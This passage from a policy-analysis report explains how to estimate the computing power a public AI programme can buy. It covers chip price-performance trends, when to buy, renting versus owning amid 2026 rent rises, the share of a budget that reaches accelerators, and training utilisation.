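Price-performance also depends on who is buying. In Epoch AI's series, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 buys 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. The figure is 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and only 2.3 for Nvidia's best chip, even counting its 4-bit speed.

Much of this gap comes from the prices Epoch AI uses. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so its prices include its profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's partner is Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges production, so the price of Google's chips includes Broadcom's profit but no profit for Google.

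A chip seller's margin can greatly reduce how much performance a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU in the first version of Blackwell, costs about 6,400 dollars to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for 30,000 to 40,000 dollars. If Nvidia kept the chips and paid a partner twice the production cost, or 12,800 dollars each, a dollar would buy about 4.7 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, not far below the TPU v6e. The deal is hypothetical, but it suggests that most of the TPU's advantage comes from the seller's smaller profit rather than from a better chip.

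The cost of designing each generation of TPU offsets some of Google's advantage, but procurement prices don't include it. Peak speed per dollar also doesn't account for differences in memory, networking and software, which can make a cheap chip less useful for a large training run.

A government can't normally buy TPUs at the price Google pays. Epoch AI considers that price a fair basis for comparison only while Google is the sole direct customer. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, but Epoch AI's series doesn't yet include those sales, so the terms a public buyer could get are uncertain.

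The estimate for a programme that will buy Nvidia chips should therefore start from Nvidia's prices. The late-2025 average for Nvidia's main chips (the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300) is about 6.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision, 30 per cent below the uncorrected average for all chips. The growth rate is almost the same, at 38 per cent a year.

When comparing a public programme with Google, p(public) and p(industry) need different values. At late-2025 prices, the TPU v6e gives Google more than three times as much rated speed per dollar as a government would get from Nvidia's main chips. Assuming equal price-performance would overstate the public share by the same factor. The error is much smaller for a comparison with a company that buys most of its chips from Nvidia.

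Buyers of the same chip pay different amounts, according to reports in Epoch AI's documentation. In March 2024 analysts told CNBC that an H100 cost between 25,000 and 40,000 dollars, though some of those prices may have included part of a server. That September the Financial Times, quoting SemiAnalysis, put it at 20,000 to 23,000 dollars. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest cloud companies pay about 3.2 million dollars for a GB200 rack and smaller ones about 3.5 million, 9 per cent more. A university that buys a few servers has less bargaining power than either. List prices are therefore a safe assumption for small purchases, but they probably overstate the cost of an order of thousands of chips.

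Some price series include the server as well as the chip. Epoch AI's separate comparison of leading GPUs divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so an estimate based on it needs a larger chip share, a, than one based on the 2026 series.

### Trend, roadmap or constant price

The projected computing power of Britain's planned 2030 machine depends heavily on the method of projection. If price-performance stays at the late-2025 level for Nvidia chips, the machine's chip budget of about 520 million dollars would buy 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 32,000 H100-equivalents.

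Because the budget is in current money, the growth rate must be too, which lowers the corrected rate from 40 per cent to about 37 per cent a year. Over four years that multiplies price-performance by 3.5, so the same budget buys about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's uncorrected average and its 45 per cent rate in current dollars would have given about 200,000.

Assuming a constant price suits a purchase within a few months, or one for which the buyer already has a quotation. For a later purchase, it gives a low estimate of how much compute the money will buy. The NAIRR Task Force in effect assumed a constant price, since it made no allowance for falling prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the price of a given chip had typically fluctuated by a factor of about 1.5 since 2019. Prices sometimes rise, so a shortage at the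 time of purchase could leave a programme with less compute than the constant-price estimate.

A vendor's product roadmap gives better information about the next chip than a trend does, because it describes a specific product. But it usually omits the price, and the vendor chooses which speeds to advertise. NVIDIA lists a 4-bit training speed of 35,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and calls this 3.5 times Blackwell's speed. That compares Rubin with the first version of Blackwell, and it is only 2.3 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra. If a Rubin GPU costs 50 per cent more than a Blackwell Ultra GPU, speed per dollar rises by 56 per cent. If it costs twice as much, the rise is only 17 per cent. We also can't tell from the 4-bit speeds how much faster Rubin will be at 16 bits.

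Roadmaps rarely help with purchases four or more years away, so a programme like Britain's or the later rounds of the NAIRR plan has to rely on a trend. The trend is more useful for the growth rate than for the starting level. Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs estimated them once from the general GPU trend line and once from the Nvidia GPUs that developers had used. The estimates based on the GPUs used were about twice as high on average. Epoch AI judged these more accurate for individual systems, but found the growth rate from the trend line more robust.

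The same combination works for a public budget. The analyst takes p₀ from a current quotation for a chip the programme could buy, at the precision it will use, and applies the trend only to later years. If a roadmap covers the purchase date and someone has reported a price, the analyst can use that chip's performance and price instead of the trend for that instalment.

A reasonable central value for growth in price-performance is 40 per cent a year in constant dollars. A low case of 30 per cent is close to the 2.5-year doubling time that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred, and a high case of 50 per cent is close to Epoch AI's uncorrected figure. Over six years, price-performance would grow by a factor of 4.8 in the low case, 7.5 in the central case and 11.4 in the high case.

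## Choosing when to buy and whether to rent

A later purchase buys faster chips but leaves fewer years to use them. The dates of the instalments are therefore a separate assumption, and an analyst can calculate how much they change the total compute.

### The best date for a single purchase

Suppose a programme spends its money at year t and counts all the work its chips do until year E. Price-performance grows by a factor G each year, where G = 1 + g, so Epoch AI's trend of 49 per cent a year means G = 1.49. Waiting until year t multiplies the speed a dollar buys by G^t and leaves E − t years of use (the T in the main formula). The FLOP obtained are therefore proportional to

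G^t × (E − t)

The derivative with respect to t is G^t × [(E − t) × ln G − 1]. This is zero when E − t = 1/ln G, so the best purchase date is

t = E − 1/ln G

A six-year programme gets the most FLOP by buying all its hardware 1/ln G years before it ends. For G = 1.49, that is about 2.5 years before the end, or about 3.5 years in. If hardware bought at the start produces 1 unit of compute a year, buying at the start yields 6 units by the end of year six, and buying at year 3.5 yields 10.1. With growth of 40 per cent a year, the best date is year 3 and the yield is 8.2.

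Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), asked when to start a calculation of fixed size so as to finish it soonest, if computing power doubles every 18 months. They found that a job that would take less than 26 months on current hardware should start immediately, while a longer job should wait until a new machine could do it in 26 months. The threshold in years is 1/ln G, where G is the annual growth factor, so it would be about 36 months if computing power grew by 40 per cent a year. On 90 million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips at late-2025 prices, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 110 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so waiting would only delay it. A run ten times as large would take about three years on the same chips, which is roughly the length beyond which waiting would mean finishing sooner.

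Both versions of the rule depend on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012), a guide to the pitfalls of scientific simulation that includes the same argument, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. The rule for total FLOP also assumes that work done in year six is worth as much as work done in year one. If the research value of a FLOP falls by more than a third each year, the programme should buy immediately, even at 49 per cent growth. Waiting 3.5 years would also leave the programme's researchers without a machine in the meantime, which few legislatures would accept.

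### One purchase or three

Staggered purchases are a compromise between buying now and waiting. A programme could spend its budget in three equal instalments at years 0, 2 and 4, similar to the rounds in the NAIRR plan but with no delay before the machines open. If the first instalment's machines produce 1 unit of compute a year, they yield 6 units by year six. The second instalment buys machines 2.22 times as fast, which yield 8.9 units over four years, and the third buys machines 4.93 times as fast, which yield 9.9 units over two years. The total is about 24.7 units, compared with 18 if the programme spends everything at the start.

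| Annual growth in price-performance | Everything at year 0 | Years 0, 2 and 4 | Everything at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 18 | 13.0 | 18 (year 0) |
| 30% | 18 | 18.5 | 20.3 (year 2.2) |
| 40% | 18 | 21.5 | 24.7 (year 3.0) |
| 49% | 18 | 24.7 | 30.3 (year 3.5) |

Staggering purchases produces more FLOP only if price-performance grows by more than about 28 per cent a year. At 30 per cent it makes almost no difference, and at the 6 per cent that Epoch AI measured up to mid-2024, it would reduce the total by more than a quarter.

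These totals include only work done by the end of year six. Counting six full years of work from every machine gives a total of 48.9 for the three instalments at 49 per cent growth, about half of it from work done after the programme's money has run out. There is then no best date to buy, because each further year of waiting increases the total.

### Why a frontier-sized run cannot wait

Waiting can increase the total compute a programme buys while reducing its chance of training a model near the frontier. A single run lasts perhaps 100 days whenever it starts, so its size depends only on the machine's speed. The speed that the same budget buys grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, while frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. Each year's delay cuts the programme's largest possible run, as a share of the frontier, by about 70 per cent. After 3.5 years, the same budget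 would buy four times the speed, but frontier runs would be about 280 times as large, so the programme's share would be a seventieth of what it could have been at the start.

Spending the budget in instalments has the same problem. Even if all three instalments went into one machine, that machine would be only 2.7 times as fast at year 4 as one bought with the whole budget at year 0, while the frontier would have grown by a factor of 625. A programme that wants a frontier-sized run should spend as much as it can as early as it can. But waiting helps if the target is fixed, such as a model of GPT-4's size.

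### Procurement delay

The estimates so far assume that the chips start work on the day the agency awards the money. In practice, providers first have to choose a supplier, place an order, and often build or refit a data centre. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, IREN, a company that builds data centres and rents out chips, reported taking about 14 months from groundworks to a working cluster. It compared this with a global average of 18 months for a 50-megawatt building alone, though it had an interest in looking fast. Public programmes often allow longer, with about two years in the NAIRR plan and about four in Britain's.

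The size of the loss depends on when the provider fixes the hardware and its price. The table uses 49 per cent growth and counts work done up to year six.

| Time from award to service | Everything at year 0, hardware fixed at award | Three instalments, hardware fixed at award | Three instalments, hardware fixed at start of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| One year | 15 | 16.6 | 24.7 |
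| Two years | 12 | 8.4 | 18.7 |

If providers must specify the chips when they win the award, a one-year delay cuts the output of the three instalments by a third and removes most of their advantage over a single purchase. With a two-year delay, the last machine opens just as the counting period ends, and the single purchase produces more. But if the contract fixes the budget and lets the provider choose the chips shortly before delivery, a one-year delay barely reduces the instalments' output, because better chips make up for the lost time. Whether the contract allows this later choice may affect the total more than whether the programme makes one purchase or three.

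### The break-even point between renting and owning

Renting avoids most of the delay and leaves the programme free to change chips. Whether it is cheaper depends on how long the programme would use the hardware it bought. If P is the cost of putting a chip into service, c is the hourly cost of running it and r is the hourly rent, owning becomes cheaper after

P / (r − c) hours

The simplest version uses Epoch AI's 2025 price of 26,000 dollars for an H100 and a rent of 2.35 dollars an hour, and sets c to zero. Buying breaks even after about 11,100 hours, or 15 months of continuous use. This makes owning look too cheap, because the 26,000 dollars covers only the card, while the rent also covers the rest of the server, the building, electricity, maintenance, the provider's profit and usually at least some of the network.

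A fairer comparison adds those costs to the purchase price. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites an estimate of 5.7 million dollars to buy and deploy a GB300 rack and 240,000 to 410,000 dollars a year to run it. The 5.7 million dollars is about 1.8 times the price of the rack's 72 GPUs. At the same ratio, an H100 would cost about 47,000 dollars to buy and deploy, and it would cost about 50 cents an hour to run. These are rough values carried over from a different chip, and they leave out the cost of staff who help a public programme's users.

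| Hourly rent | Break-even, card only | Break-even, with deployment and running costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| $2.35 | 1.3 years | 2.9 years |
| $3.92 | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |

Chinese sale and rental quotations for whole H100 servers provide a partial check on the estimate. In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* listed 3.21 million yuan to buy a server and 84,000 yuan a month to rent one for five years. The purchase price equals about 38 months' rent, excluding the owner's building and power costs. The servers may not be identical, and American export controls distort Chinese prices, so the quotations support little more than the general size of the estimate.

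Assuming continuous use also favours buying. If a programme uses its own H100 only 60 per cent of the time, and would otherwise have rented by the hour at 3.92 dollars, buying breaks even after 2.9 years instead of 1.6.

The choice between renting and buying depends heavily on the forecast of rents. The calculation so far assumes that rents stay constant. At 2.35 dollars an hour, renting the speed of one H100 for six years would then cost about 124,000 dollars, compared with about 73,000 to own the chip. If the rent for a given speed instead fell by 29 per cent a year, as 40 per cent annual growth in price-performance implies, renting would cost about 53,000 dollars.

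### The rise in rents in 2026

SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 contracts rose from 1.70 dollars an hour in October 2025 to 2.35 in March 2026. According to its report *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the market had expected H100 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. If rents had fallen by 29 per cent a year, they would have reached about 1.48 dollars by March. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for running AI models, particularly as agents, and to a shortage of memory chips that held back new servers.

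SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, but it also sells the full data and arranges some of the deals. Its public record, in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, gives a one-year range only up to April 2026, so later months require other measures. 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports prices from Ornn, which runs a platform for trading compute. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), from the news site EconoTimes, compares actual transactions with advertised rates. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, collected list prices for AIMultiple, which sells AI automation services.

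| Date | Measure | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 2.10 to 2.70 |
| Early August 2026 | Hourly rent (Ornn) | 2.69 |
| 7 September 2026 | Hourly rent (Ornn) | 3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions (EconoTimes) | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised median (EconoTimes) | 3.53 |
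| November 2026 | Reserved, list median (Sarı) | 3.26 |
| November 2026 | On demand, list median (Sarı) | 3.92 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Composite of spot and contract prices (SemiAnalysis) | 2.82 |

The rows use different price measures, so the change from 1.70 to 3.92 does not show how much prices rose. List prices leave out negotiated discounts, and in October the advertised median was 29 per cent above the transaction price. One-year contract prices rose about 40 per cent up to April. Sellers report larger increases on some renewals. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Nvidia has an interest in reporting such increases because it gains when buyers believe that its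 chips hold their value.

Late in the year, rents for newer chips began to fall. The hourly rent for a B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen from 4.55 dollars a year earlier to 7.72 at the end of October, then fell to 7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The figures come from Liquid Compute, which is building an exchange for computing capacity and whose chief executive blamed new American export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relayed an executive's claim that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. The executive's company runs AI models for customers, so it benefits from lower rents. By 3 December, however, three index providers, including SemiAnalysis and Ornn, were describing rents as fairly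 stable, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Their data come mostly from neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and may miss changes at the largest cloud providers.

### What rising rents do to the model

H100 rents partly reflect how scarce working chips are today, so a rise in rents does not prove that price-performance has stopped improving. But rents and price-performance are linked. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices in early 2026 by much more than their costs rose, and Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before those increases. If price-performance stayed flat for two years and then grew by 49 per cent a year, the three instalments would yield 14.4 by year six, a fifth less than spending everything at the start would.

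Rented hardware already shows a weaker trend. In Sarı's November medians, a B300 costs 2.4 times as much per hour as an H100. At 16-bit precision, it is at most about 2.5 times as fast, if it matches the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack. A dollar of rent therefore buys only about 6 per cent more training speed on a B300 than on an H100, whereas a dollar spent on purchasing hardware in late 2025 bought 55 per cent more with GB300s than with H100s. A programme that plans to rent should start from current rents and test a case in which they do not fall. It should not use AI service prices as a proxy for rents, because Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the two moved in opposite directions during 2026.

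### Contract lengths and annual budgets

Renting looks most attractive for a single large run, because the programme could in principle spend a whole year's money on 100 days of computing. The NAIRR plan's 375 million dollars a year would buy and put into service about 8,000 H100s at 47,000 dollars each, enough for a 100-day run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The same money would rent about 40,000 H100s for 100 days at 3.92 dollars an hour each, enough for a run five times as large.

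Few providers would accept such a contract. SemiAnalysis found that most large neoclouds want at least a one-year term and prefer two or three. Developers usually secure very large clusters with contracts of four or five years. Supply is also tight: in early 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left. With a one-year minimum at 2.35 dollars per chip per hour, the 375 million dollars would rent about 18,000 chips. The largest training run could then use only a little more than twice as much compute as the largest run on purchased chips, although the programme could use the other 265 days for smaller projects.

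Long contracts are also much cheaper per year. *Adding It Up*, a newsletter on AI markets, used company disclosures to compare prices for a megawatt of AI computing capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A megawatt cost about 40 million dollars a year on contracts of three to six months, and 9.7 to 18.7 million a year on five-year contracts. An agency that receives its money one year at a time may be unable to promise five years of rent, so it could pay two to four times as much for the same capacity. Prepayment is another obstacle. IREN reported a five-year contract in which the customer paid about 90 per cent of the cost of the GPUs in advance.

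Buying fits an annual budget better than renting in one respect, because a single appropriation can pay for the whole machine. The agency still needs money for electricity and staff every year, but it keeps the hardware if a later legislature cuts the programme. However, the agency has to buy when the money arrives, which may be during a shortage. An estimate for a public programme should therefore take its purchase dates from the budget process, and use the best date from the formula only to show how much FLOP the programme loses by buying on those dates.

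## Estimating how much of the budget reaches the chips

Public budgets rarely give *a*, the share of the money that will pay for accelerators. Britain's plan for its 2030 machine is an exception. For other programmes, an analyst can either assume the whole budget buys accelerators (*a* = 1) or work out what else it has to cover.

### The exclusive-spending assumption

Under the exclusive-spending assumption, every instalment goes entirely to computing hardware, and someone else pays to house, power and operate it. In the strictest form, "hardware" means only the accelerators, so a = 1 and p is the price-performance of a chip. A looser form also sets a to 1 but takes p from the price of a complete server, which leaves out the network, the building, electricity and staff. For the same budget, the two forms can give compute estimates that differ by a factor of 1.6, so analysts should state which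 price they use.

The assumption is popular because it needs no cost breakdown, which a programme that exists only as a proposal may not have. It also gives an upper bound, because compute is proportional to a, which cannot be more than 1. For example, if 750 million dollars' worth of bare chips could not train a given model in the time available, the real programme could not either. But if the bare chips could do three times the necessary work, whether the programme could train the model depends on a.

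The result is an upper bound only with respect to a. The true total could still be higher if the analyst has set price-performance or utilisation too low. In a comparison with industry, the assumption about a cancels out only if both sides spend about the same share of their budgets on chips.

### A breakdown of training costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed published cost breakdown. Developers publish little about their spending, so the study estimates costs from hardware prices, chip-hours and lists of contributors.

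For hardware, it starts with the price of one GPU and multiplies by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server. Over three generations of Nvidia chips, an eight-GPU server cost on average 1.64 times as much as eight separate GPUs. It then multiplies by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, which accounts for about 19 per cent of a cluster's cost in one estimate based on an Nvidia reference design. A cluster therefore costs about 20,200 dollars for each 10,000 dollar GPU, so chips make up about half of the price.

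A training run uses up only part of the hardware's value, so Cottier and colleagues amortise the cost by charging each run for the value the hardware loses during it. They assume hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value a year as better chips arrive. On this basis, GPT-4's final training run cost about 40 million dollars, including electricity, on hardware that cost about 800 million dollars to buy.

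For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the study also covers experiments and research staff. It multiplies the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4 to allow for experiments. For staff, it counts the people credited on each paper, estimates how much of their time they spent on the model, and assumes median pay of 330,000 dollars a year, including company shares. The time estimates are very rough, and for most of the models they range from 5 to 80 per cent of a full-time job for each contributor.

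The percentages that result have different denominators:

| Percentage of | Chips | Rest of server | Network between servers | Energy | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster purchase price | 49 | 32 | 19 | not counted | not counted |
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run | 44 | 29 | 17 | 9 | not counted |
| Amortised cost of developing the model | 23–32 | 15–22 | 9–13 | 2–6 | 29–49 |

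(The first row follows from the two multipliers. The chip range in the last row comes from applying the first row's 49 per cent to the study's range for all hardware, 47 to 64 per cent.)

The network's share falls from 19 per cent to as little as 9 only because the total includes more costs, so adding percentages from different rows would be meaningless. The staff range also depends on how one values equity, and falls to 19 to 33 per cent without it.

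The last two rows are also unsuitable for a public budget because they use amortised costs. A government that buys a cluster pays the full price at the start, whereas the study assigns only a fraction of that price to each model. GPT-4's amortised hardware cost was about 90 million dollars over the whole of its development, and the study's ranges then imply a staff cost of roughly 40 to 95 million. The same staff would make up only about 5 to 11 per cent of the total if the hardware were counted at its 800 million dollar purchase price. Their share would be higher if the developer kept them on for the rest of the hardware's life.

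### Servers, buildings and electricity

GPUs make up a larger share of the server price in newer hardware. For the GB200, Epoch AI's price range has a midpoint of 37,500 dollars per GPU, or 2.7 million for the 72 in a rack. SemiAnalysis estimates that smaller cloud companies pay about 3.5 million for the rack, so the GPUs account for 77 per cent of the price. The multiplier is therefore 1.3 rather than 1.64, at the bottom of the range that Cottier and colleagues considered plausible. One likely reason is that the GB200 price covers a module that also contains an ordinary processor. The 77 per cent is still the right figure if p comes from the same module price.

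For the other layers, Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it GB200 racks. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the facility costs 38 billion dollars up front and 0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership.

That 60 per cent is a share of annual cost, with purchases spread over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI puts the annual total at 8.5 billion dollars and charges 24 per cent of the purchase price each year for servers and networks, but only 13 per cent for buildings, which last longer. Servers at 5.1 billion a year therefore cost about 21 billion to buy, or 56 per cent of the initial outlay. The same arithmetic gives about 24 billion for servers and network together, which leaves roughly 3 billion, or 12 per cent, for the network. (This last figure is a small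 difference between rounded numbers, so it could easily be off by a third.)

Bernstein analysts estimate that storage accounts for 1 to 1.5 per cent of capital spending on a commercial AI data centre, and network switches alone for about 3 per cent, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. A public machine probably needs more storage per chip, because thousands of projects keep their own data on it. A reasonable working figure for network and storage together is 15 per cent of the cluster price, which is between the 12 per cent from the data centre model and the 19 per cent in the 2024 study.

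Estimates of the building's cost vary more. In its database of large AI sites, Epoch AI puts the typical cost at 44 billion dollars per gigawatt of server power, of which 30 billion is for computing equipment and 14 billion for everything else. A new building with its cooling and electrical systems therefore adds 47 cents to each dollar of equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that equipment takes 80 per cent of capital spending, which would reduce the addition to 25 cents.

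These figures describe sites far larger than most public machines. Epoch AI's earlier cost model, for a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers, gave an annual cost of 10.8 million dollars per megawatt, compared with 8.5 million in the newer one. The servers and several prices changed as well as the size, so the difference does not measure economies of scale. Location may matter less than expected. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* gave provisional estimates of total costs that were similar in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, because cheaper American energy offset more expensive construction.

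Electricity is easier to calculate. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71 per cent of its rated power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 h × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

At American prices, a year's electricity costs about 2.5 per cent of the price of the servers and network. Over six years that adds up to a moderate 15 per cent. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so running the same equipment in Britain for six years would cost about 45 per cent of its purchase price.

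### Staff, data and software

In the data centre model, maintenance, labour, taxes and water cost about 0.3 billion dollars a year, or 1.3 per cent of the price of the equipment. Including electricity, running costs come to less than 4 per cent a year, whereas the NAIRR plan allowed up to 20 per cent.

Some of this gap exists because 20 per cent was a ceiling, not a forecast. But a company's data centre may also serve a few expert teams, while a public one has to help thousands of researchers move their data, adapt their programs and share the machine fairly. Even a small site needs engineers around the clock, and it has fewer chips to spread their salaries across. For a mid-sized public machine, a plausible assumption is that running costs other than electricity come to 4 per cent of the cluster's cost each year. For a 460 million dollar cluster, that would pay for about 60 staff at 200,000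 dollars each and leave about 6 million dollars a year for maintenance.

Research staff, data and software are harder to estimate, because a programme can pay for as much or as little of them as it likes. AI companies, which have to pay for all of it, offer one guide. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. As percentages of total expenses:

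| Company and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42 | 28 | 30 (with other costs) | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months | 45 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Z.ai, first half | 59 | 3 | 23 | 15 |

Compute makes up between 57 and 70 per cent of expenses at Anthropic and the Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* says OpenAI probably fits the same pattern, but its finances were too unclear to include. The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published before listing their shares. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they rest on press reports of its internal projections.

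Only part of the money spent on compute pays for chips, because rents also cover the provider's other costs and its profit. In the gigawatt model, servers make up 60 per cent of annual cost and GPUs make up roughly four-fifths of the price of a server, so about half of each dollar of cost pays for chips. At that rate, even the three companies, which are devoted to building large models, spend only about 29 to 35 per cent of their total expenses on chips, before deducting the provider's profit.

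### Three shares for a 750 million dollar budget

Suppose a programme has $750 million to buy a machine and run it for six years. How much of that it can spend on accelerators depends on what else the budget has to cover.

In the lean case, an existing laboratory provides the building, electricity and staff, and the programme buys only the cluster.

The central case adds running costs and the refit of an existing hall. The refit costs 23.5 cents per dollar of cluster, half as much as a new building. Electricity at American prices adds 15 cents over six years, and operating staff, maintenance and user support add 24 cents. Each dollar of cluster therefore takes 1.625 dollars of the budget, so the programme can afford a cluster costing 750 / 1.625 = 462 million dollars.

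In the full-service case, the programme also spends 15 per cent of the budget on research staff, the same as MiniMax's staff share, and 10 per cent on data and software, which is a guess. The remaining 562.5 million pays for the cluster, a new building at 47 cents per dollar of cluster, and operation at the full 20 per cent a year that the NAIRR plan allowed. Each dollar spent on the cluster now requires 2.67 dollars in total, so the cluster can cost only 211 million.

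In all three cases, network and storage take 15 per cent of the cluster price, and accelerators take 77 per cent of what is left. In millions of dollars:

| | Lean | Central | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Research staff | 0 | 0 | −112 |
| Data and software | 0 | 0 | −75 |
| Building, cooling and electrical systems | 0 | −108 | −99 |
| Electricity for six years | 0 | −69 | −32 |
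| Operating staff, maintenance and user support | 0 | −111 | −221 |
| Network and storage | −112 | −69 | −32 |
| Rest of the servers | −147 | −90 | −41 |
| **Left for accelerators** | **491** | **302** | **138** |
| **Share, a** | **0.65** | **0.40** | **0.18** |

(Some columns are off by a million because of rounding.)

At 37,500 dollars per GPU, the programme gets about 13,100 GPUs in the lean case, 8,100 in the central case and 3,700 in the full-service case. Under the strict exclusive-spending assumption, it would get 20,000.

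These shares apply if p comes from the price of the chip or its module. If p comes from the price of a complete server, the shares are 0.85, 0.52 and 0.24. If p comes from the price of a single GPU card, the older multipliers may fit better. Chips would then be about half the cluster price, and the shares would fall to 0.49, 0.30 and 0.14.

In the central case, accelerators account for 53 per cent of spending on the cluster and the refit, before running costs. The share is the same in the British plan, which is a rough check on the estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because the cost of the refit is an assumption.

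The full-service share is the least certain of the three. Some computing centres may include a building charge in their operating costs, in which case the table includes the building twice. Removing the duplicate raises the share to 0.22.

### Costs the host already pays

An estimate that counts only hardware can be nearly right if the programme's host already covers most of the other costs. In the lean case, assuming that the whole budget buys complete servers overstates the number of chips by only about 18 per cent, which is less than the uncertainty in the price. In the full-service case, the same assumption overstates the number by a factor of four, and assuming that the whole budget buys bare chips overstates it by a factor of more than five.

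Two programmes with the same announced budget can therefore end up with very different machines. A national laboratory may already have an empty machine hall, a long-term power contract and permanent engineers, while a new institute may have to pay for all of these out of its award. The analyst has to check the terms of the award to see what it must cover. A university that offers a free building, for example, may still charge overheads to the grant, which the analyst has to deduct as well.

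Hosts often cover some costs but not others, so each cost needs to be checked separately. If the host provides the building and staff but the programme pays for electricity, the share of the budget that reaches the chips is about 0.57 at American electricity prices. At three times those prices it is about 0.45, so a cheap power contract can be worth more than $80 million of chips.

The host's spare electrical capacity also limits what it can contribute. At 24 billion dollars per gigawatt, the lean case's 750 million dollar cluster has a rated power of about 31 megawatts, or 36 with cooling and other overheads. A laboratory with 10 megawatts to spare could not house it, even if it were willing to pay the bills. The programme would have to buy a smaller cluster or pay for new electrical capacity, which would move it towards the central case.

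Money from the host is still public money if the host is a public body. Leaving out the host's costs is correct when estimating how many chips a particular budget can buy. To estimate what the computing costs the country, the analyst should add the host's spending to the budget and then use the central or full-service share.

The share can also change between instalments. A building outlasts its chips, so a second purchase for the same site might not need another refit. Without the refit, the central share rises from 0.40 to 0.47. If the legislature pays for electricity and staff through a separate annual budget, the analyst should not deduct either from the purchase money, provided later legislatures are likely to keep paying.

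## Estimating how much of the installed capacity reaches a training run

A programme's peak capacity is the number of chips it has bought multiplied by their rated speed, but no training run gets all of it. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, which describes how a non-profit research institute shares out thousands of GPUs, distinguishes several measures that help explain why. Availability is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work, occupancy is the share of available time assigned to a job, and utilisation is the share of the chips' capacity that the job uses. In the model, lost availability shortens T and poor utilisation lowers u. The share of time, r, is narrower than occupancy because it counts only the hours that go to the training run being estimated.

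### Utilisation

For a finished run, utilisation is

u = training FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds)

A run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP and takes 30 days on 1,000 H100s has a utilisation of 39 per cent. The training FLOP include only the arithmetic the model requires. If the developer saves memory by calculating some values twice, the repeated work doesn't count.

Utilisation also varies between phases of training. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, than for the main phase. Their article gives 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. If four-fifths of a run's FLOP go to the main phase at 35 per cent utilisation and one-fifth to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, overall utilisation is 23 per cent, because reinforcement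 learning takes almost half of the chip time. Weighting the two rates by their shares of FLOP would incorrectly give 30 per cent.

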